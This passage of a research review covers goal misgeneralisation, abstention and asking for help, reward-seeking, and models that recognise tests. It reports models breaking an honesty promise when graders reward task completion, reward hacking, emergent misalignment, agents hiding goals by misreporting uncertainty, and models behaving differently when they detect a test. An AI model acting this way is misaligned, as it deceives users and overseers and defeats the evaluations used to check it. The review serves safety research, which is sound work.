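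The two best methods were much simpler. One asked for help when the agent's most probable action had a low probability. The other asked with a fixed probability at every step, so the chance that it had asked grew the longer a level lasted. This rule worked only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If the wall were deadly, help would often come too late. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) describes an earlier version of the experiment. There, asking when the agent was unsure of its next action always beat not asking, but the agent tended to ask after making a mistake instead of in time to prevent it.

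Plaut suggests that the detectors failed because moving a small yellow coin is a subtler change than those they were designed for. Rejectron's approach might suit this problem better because it looks for disagreement between candidates rather than for strange inputs. Here the candidates would be "get the coin" and "reach the wall", which require the same moves in training but different ones when the coin is elsewhere. The approach would first need a way to generate both candidates.

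Language models already produce a measure of confidence, the probability they give to their chosen answer. Plaut and co-authors tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. In models further trained for chat, these probabilities did not match the actual rate of correct answers, but they were higher on average for right answers than for wrong ones. This difference was clearer in more capable models, and it can be enough to decide when to abstain. If a model gives 90% to all its right answers and 80% to all its wrong ones, a threshold of 85% separates them perfectly, even though neither figure is accurate. Confidence is less useful when a shortcut fails, as with the blond men in the celebrity photos.

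Developers can also give agents built on language models permission to quit. In a 2025 study that Plaut summarises, researchers gave 12 models 144 tasks with simulated tools and added one of two texts to the instructions. The shorter text mentioned that the agent could quit at any time. The longer one also required it to quit if it could not rule out harm or lacked the information to act safely. Another language model rated safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

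| Added text | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Option to quit | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| Option to quit, with conditions | +0.40 | −0.03 |

The gain in safety was large for such a simple change, and larger still, at 0.64, for the commercial models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. But the study used a single benchmark. It also didn't test a prompt that urged caution without mentioning quitting, so the gain may not have come from the option to quit. And it measured how agents respond to risk, not whether they recognise that a situation is unlike their training.

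### The costs of holding back

One objection to the formal guarantees is the computation they need. Testable learning, which accepts or rejects a whole data set, was meant to need less computation than judging each input separately. But Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that the two problems are about equally hard if nothing is known about the training distribution. Their proof turns a learner that can only reject whole data sets into one that rejects single inputs.

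If the original learner detects a difference between the training and deployment data, the new learner can use it to divide the inputs into regions. It repeats this until each region either passes the test or contains inputs almost entirely from one source. It then rejects the regions that consist almost entirely of deployment inputs.

So even halfspaces are probably out of reach without further assumptions. An efficient method for them would also solve the open problem of learning rules of the form "(A and B) or (C and D)" from examples, which most researchers believe is intractable.

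Developers can get around this obstacle by letting the learner request labels for inputs it chooses before deployment, which makes halfspaces tractable again. They can also assume that the training data follow a well-behaved distribution, such as a normal distribution. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives much faster algorithms for rejecting single inputs under such assumptions, for several types of rule. But real images and medical records are unlikely to follow such distributions exactly.

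A more practical worry is that systems will abstain too often. The rejection rate in deployment is at most the rate in training plus the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event. If green papayas rise from 2% of the fruit to 20% and nothing else changes, this distance is 18 percentage points, so a system that rejects 3% of papayas in training rejects at most 21% in deployment. With the yellow pixel the distance is 100 points, so the limit allows a system to reject everything, and Rejectron does reject every photo because of a pixel that almost certainly doesn't matter. A learner with a suitable built-in preference, such as one for rules that use few features, would rule out the XOR rule and could answer. Systems that can abstain therefore still need good inductive biases, because a system that treats every conceivable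 rule as a serious possibility can hardly ever act.

Rejections can also mostly affect certain groups of people. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss commercial systems that judged gender from photos and often failed on dark-skinned faces, probably because they had trained on light-skinned ones. A selective classifier might instead refuse to answer for dark-skinned people, which could also harm them. Collecting more varied data is a better remedy. AISI warns that when a system abstains on difficult inputs, its responses to them aren't available for training, although these may be the ones it most needs to learn from.

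Asking for help takes people's time. If 1,000 agents each make 100 decisions an hour and ask about 1% of them, they produce 1,000 questions an hour. At one minute per question, answering them takes about 17 people. The theorems guarantee that questions eventually become rare, but a distribution shift can affect all the agents at once, so the questions may arrive together. If there are too many, people may switch the system off, as a hospital did with the sepsis alerts in the spring of 2020. Plaut replies that nobody should deploy agents for high-stakes work without at least partial supervision, but expects commercial pressure to make some companies do it anyway.

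An agent might also avoid asking for help because it has goals a supervisor would disapprove of. Plaut accepts that such an agent would probably misreport its uncertainty. He wants asking for help to be part of training, so that the agent remains unsure of its true objective and has a reason to find out. He does not offer this approach as a way to catch an agent with such goals after deployment.

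## Will goals learned in training carry over to deployment?

An agent can learn a goal its supervisor would disapprove of even if training rewarded only the right behaviour. It can then keep its skills in new conditions but use them to do the wrong thing, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. This differs from a classifier misreading an X-ray from a new hospital, where some of its skill has failed to carry over.

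*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. The paper distinguishes the *intended objective*, which training rewards, from the *behavioural objective*, which the agent's actions appear to serve. To decide whether an agent has a behavioural objective, the paper compares two explanations of its movements in new conditions: the agent is optimising some reward function, or it is following a policy with no goal. The agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward and the first explanation makes its movements more probable than the second does. This definition concerns only behaviour, so it can apply to a small network that has no thoughts about its goals.

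An incompetent agent can cause accidents, but a competent agent with the wrong goal may be more dangerous because it can use its skills to bring about outcomes that an incompetent one would never reach.

### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and nothing else earns any. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels where it was placed at random. The agents still handled the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Further tests suggested that they had learned to move right rather than to look for the wall there.

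"Get the coin" and "run right" earn the same reward in every training level, so the reward does not favour either goal. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn whichever goal is easier, for example because it depends on simpler features or gives more frequent feedback. They name two preconditions for the failure. Training must be varied enough to produce skills that work elsewhere, and some *proxy* (a stand-in for the intended goal) must match the goal in training but differ from it later. Both conditions are common in realistic tasks.

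Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more random placement helped further. Even without random placement, the coin had some influence on the agents, since they missed it less often than they would have if they couldn't see it.

Varying the goal's position does not always work so easily. In a maze game, a mouse learned to reach a piece of cheese in the top right corner, and still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. When the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training, the mouse still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large. The two games differ in other ways, but a few levels in which the proxy clearly fails may teach an agent more than many in which it is slightly inaccurate.

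A proxy can also be a step towards the goal. In another game, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When there were later twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless.

### Which feature becomes the goal?

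Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training had determined whether the goal was to reach yellow objects or to reach lines.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied choices like this systematically. They trained 12 agents, each to reach one kind of object in a maze, such as a red cross or a blue ring. They then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, which gave 108 agents in all. No agent saw two objects in the same maze during training, but every test maze contained two, drawn from 24 kinds that included a new colour and two new shapes. Each agent faced each of the 276 possible pairs 100 times.

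The agents might have behaved erratically, but most of their choices fitted a simple model in which every object has a score:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B))).

This model is demanding. If an agent usually picks A over B and B over C, it must pick A over C even more often. Brown and Young estimated each agent's scores from three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict its choices in the rest. Leaving out near-ties, the predictions were right for 89.7% of pairs. (This is an average over 298 agents, because they had added 190 that trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.)

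Shape usually mattered more than colour, which seems to contradict the yellow gem result. But the balance depended on the particular features. An agent trained on red crosses strongly favoured crosses over red objects, whereas one trained on red diamonds favoured red objects over diamonds. Black had the least influence, possibly because the walls were black too.

Goals from the first stage of training also persisted through the second. If both goals shared a feature, such as the cross shape, the agents valued that feature more strongly and learned to value the new feature less. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation, in which a strong cue stops a network from learning a weaker one.

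### Predicting what an agent will pursue

These patterns are regular enough to predict. Brown and Young's method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the 4.8 million weights of the agent's network with ten hidden ("latent") variables. These variables determine a value for each colour and each shape, and an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training on a goal raises its value towards a ceiling and divides the increase between its colour and shape.

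Suppose the ceiling is 4, all values start at zero, and colour and shape share each increase equally.

| Training | Value of red | Value of black | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Black cross | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In the third row, the black cross starts the second stage with a value of 2 because of its shape. It needs only 2 more, so black gains 1 instead of 2. Red keeps its value because nothing in the second stage reduces it. An agent with this history would usually choose a red ring over a black one, even though it was most recently trained on black objects.

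In general, if training runs until it converges, the latent variables w change according to

w_new = w_old + ((1/τ − v) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²) · Sᵀφ.

Here φ lists the goal's features, v is the goal's value before this stage, and 1/τ is the ceiling. The matrix S, which is the same for all agents, determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects another. The fitted strengths are 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. This explains why an agent trained on red crosses learned to pursue a shape, while one trained on red diamonds learned to pursue a colour.

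Brown and Young measured the gap between predicted and actual choices, where zero would be perfect. For training histories they had not used to fit the model, the gap was 0.153, compared with 0.368 for treating every outcome as equally likely. A version of the model that considered only the last stage of training scored 0.207, so an agent's earlier history matters. A version that ignored the order of the stages scored 0.155, so order mattered less than the table might suggest. A model fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the two-stage agents well.

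All the agents used the same type of network and training algorithm, and each training history was run only once. The method also starts from a known list of colours and shapes, and nobody has a comparable list of what a language model might come to value.

### Two policies in one language model

A language model can write as many different characters, so further training may change which character appears without changing what any of them would do. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model in which this is easy to see. They put either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" before each of a set of easy science questions, then fine-tuned a model with about a billion parameters on answers from two invented characters. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, while Bob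 does the reverse. The fine-tuned model answered as each character about half the time.

The next step was reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, with a reward for each correct answer. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%. Accuracy on the same questions with label B fell from 40% to zero, because the model now almost always answered as Alice. Training on label B had the opposite effect. The original model had scored 65.1%, so the training restored an ability that the original model had, but only for one label.

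A small calculation shows why. Let wᵢ be the share of answers that come from character i, and rᵢ that character's average reward in training. If each share is proportional to e^(ηᵢ), training changes ηᵢ at the rate

wᵢ · (rᵢ − average reward).

Suppose Alice and Bob each give half the answers, and receive rewards of 0.6 and 0 on label A. The average reward is 0.3, so training raises Alice's η and lowers Bob's by the same amount. Their behaviour on label B does not affect these changes. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, with enough training, the share of every character that receives less reward than the best ones shrinks to zero.

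They also built a version in which each prompt named a year. One character answered questions up to 2024, another up to 2025 and a third up to 2026, and each refused later ones. Training the model on 2025 questions made it answer them, and then training it on 2026 questions made it answer those, but its accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout. Developers who regularly retrain a model on its latest tasks could therefore fix each failure after it appears and still not prevent the next one.

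The experiments worked on several other models, including one with 27 billion parameters. But the researchers installed the characters themselves, and they describe the results as an existence proof. The experiments do not show how often ordinary training produces such a mixture.

### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and co-authors found a less contrived example in 2025. They fine-tuned language models to write code with security holes without telling the user, and the models then gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this *emergent misalignment*. It did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. One explanation is that the original examples made a malicious character more likely, just as the questions labelled A made Alice more likely, whereas a well-meaning character would help with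 a class.

### The proxy that every task shares

The CoinRun result suggests that a general remedy is to vary training until every proxy fails somewhere. This works for a proxy like the coin's position, but it cannot work for scoring well with the *grader*, the process that assigns rewards, because that leads to high reward in every task. When the grader is accurate, a model that aims to score well with it behaves as intended, and when the grader makes a mistake, that model gets more reward than one that does the right thing. So no training example favours the intended goal over scoring well with the grader. Invariance methods, which look for relations that hold across all environments, would keep this proxy too.

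*Reward-seeking* means working out what would earn a high reward and acting on it. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. A simple game-playing agent can exploit a flaw in the scoring without any concept of reward. A model can also be reward-seeking without reward hacking. For example, it may notice that it could cheat on a programming test, conclude that the grader would probably catch it, and solve the problem properly. Its behaviour is fine as long as it expects someone to check.

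*Physics of RL*, a blog post from March 2026, uses a toy model to explore whether more varied training would make reward-seeking more likely. In the model, every attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or does not. Whichever kind of attempt earns more reward becomes more common, and each kind improves with practice. When there is only one task, nearly all the practice at first goes to attempts that do not involve reasoning about reward. These may therefore catch up before reward-seeking spreads, even if reward-seeking initially gives an advantage.

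Small increases can compound over many tasks, since the ordinary skills may have to develop separately for each one. Suppose the odds of reward-seeking start at 1 to 1,000, and training on one task doubles them before ordinary skills catch up. Reward-seeking is still very rare. But if ten tasks each double the odds, and the habit carries over fully between tasks, the odds become roughly even, because 2^10 is 1,024.

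This conclusion assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and that it transfers between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The post calls several of the model's simplifications unrealistic. For example, in the model, getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't improve attempts that involve reasoning about reward. A reader commented that task-specific motives might make the best strategies easier to find, which would work against reward-seeking.

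Most arguments about why traits spread during training are still qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a general framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, and tests it on several training set-ups. The measurements are meant to give researchers a common way to compare and test these arguments.

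Motives other than reward-seeking could score equally well in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* groups reward-seeking with these motives and says it is far from certain that any motive in this group will arise. *Inoculation prompting* may prevent them. In this technique, the training prompt explicitly allows behaviour that developers do not want the model to learn as a general habit. A model that exploits a flawed test is then following its instructions, so the reward favours bad motives over good ones less strongly.

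### Measuring reward-seeking

As long as graders and developers want the same thing, we cannot tell from a model's behaviour which of them it is trying to satisfy. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore make the two disagree. They generate thousands of articles, memos and other documents describing a world in which, for instance, the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. They fine-tune one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents that swap the two preferences. For a coding style f, the measure is

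(rate of f when the grader wants it and users don't) − (rate of f when users want it and the grader doesn't).

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. The documents describe only what each party prefers, not how AI models respond, so the model can't simply imitate behaviour described in them.

Giving models beliefs about only the grader had not worked, because they concluded that users probably wanted the same thing. To test the improved method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please.

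They then applied it to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish its coding task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

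| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was usually honest if it believed the grader wanted honesty, and usually broke its promise if it believed the grader wanted the task done. On average over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, while choices between other parties changed comparatively little. Training the open model gpt-oss-120b for reward hacking had a similar effect, increasing its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

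This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but it does not show whether variety is the cause, because the researchers followed one run over time and did not compare narrow training with broad training. The o3 results are also weak evidence about released models, which do receive safety training. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. That was a course project, so it is weaker evidence than the original study, but it is a reason not to generalise from o3 to every model.

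### When a model recognises a test

Developers use a model's behaviour in tests to predict its behaviour in use. If a model behaves well in 1,000 tests drawn from the same conditions as real use, we can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in less than about 0.3% of cases. This inference can fail if the model can distinguish tests from real use, because it may then behave differently in each. If it recognises 95% of the tests, only the other 50 are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't detect a test, and the upper limit rises to about 6%. If it recognises all of them, the tests can't set an upper limit on how often it misbehaves in real use.

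The tests are again missing inputs that are common in deployment, in this case situations that seem real to the model. In the experiment with Alice and Bob, testing the trained model only on label A would not have revealed the refusals on label B.

When a model recognises a test, its behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. This does not show that the model would behave worse outside the test, since a well-meaning model may notice the test and act as it always does. Højmark and colleagues describe models that identified a stated grader preference as a trap and chose the option that would look better. This is one reason they changed the models' beliefs through fine-tuning instead of stating the preferences in the prompt.

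Reading a model's written reasoning only partly helps. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs that the model was thinking about a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

Some situations are also too dangerous to test. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations where an AI system could successfully go rogue. Developers can build imitations of these situations where escape is impossible, but a capable model may notice the difference. Developers must then rely on good behaviour carrying over from safe inputs to dangerous ones, which they cannot check directly.

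### Do good values generalise as well as skills?

One argument for pessimism is that feedback in training corrects an agent's skills more reliably than its goal. In CoinRun, an agent that misjudged a jump fell into the pit whatever its goal, so every level trained it to avoid obstacles. But training doesn't penalise a wrong goal that leads to the same actions as the right one, and no level trained the agent to pursue the coin itself. If this holds more generally, additional training makes a system better at pursuing its goal without necessarily correcting the goal.

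The CoinRun agent is a poor model for current systems in one respect, because it learned everything from the game and had no concept of a coin beforehand. Language models have been trained on a great deal of text about what people value before reinforcement learning begins, so "do what the user wants" may be an easy goal for them to learn. Emergent misalignment, in which training on one kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave worse in general, also suggests that a model's traits are linked, so training on good behaviour might improve its behaviour in general.

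A model's character before reinforcement learning also matters. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, when two characters earn the same high reward, the one that was more common at the start becomes more common relative to the other for as long as worse characters remain. The research group Geodesic studies such "rich-get-richer" effects in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*. A model that is mostly well-meaning before reinforcement learning could therefore stay that way, provided that good motives earn as much reward as bad ones. That condition fails when a flawed grader gives more reward for cheating.

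Experiments from 2026 give the optimists some support. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness and accepting correction improved models on a range of other alignment tests. It did not publish its training data, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to reproduce the result with open models. They succeeded with the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, which improved in subject areas missing from the training data and on separate alignment tests. It also became harder to corrupt with prompts telling it to play a harmful character. They got much weaker results with the other models they tried, and suspect that their artificial training data were not good enough for these models or that newer models had less room to improve.

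The effects of training against specific faults can also carry over. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also improved behaviour on a test the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger.

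Both studies show that better behaviour can extend well beyond the training examples, but both measured it in tests, where a reward-seeking model would also do well. If such a model learns during training that graders now reward honesty, it will be more honest wherever it expects a grader. Højmark and colleagues warn that safety training may change a model's beliefs about what earns reward without changing its underlying preferences. Their method could test for this in a model that has become more honest. Researchers would convince one copy that graders reward honesty and another that they don't, then see whether both still tell the truth.
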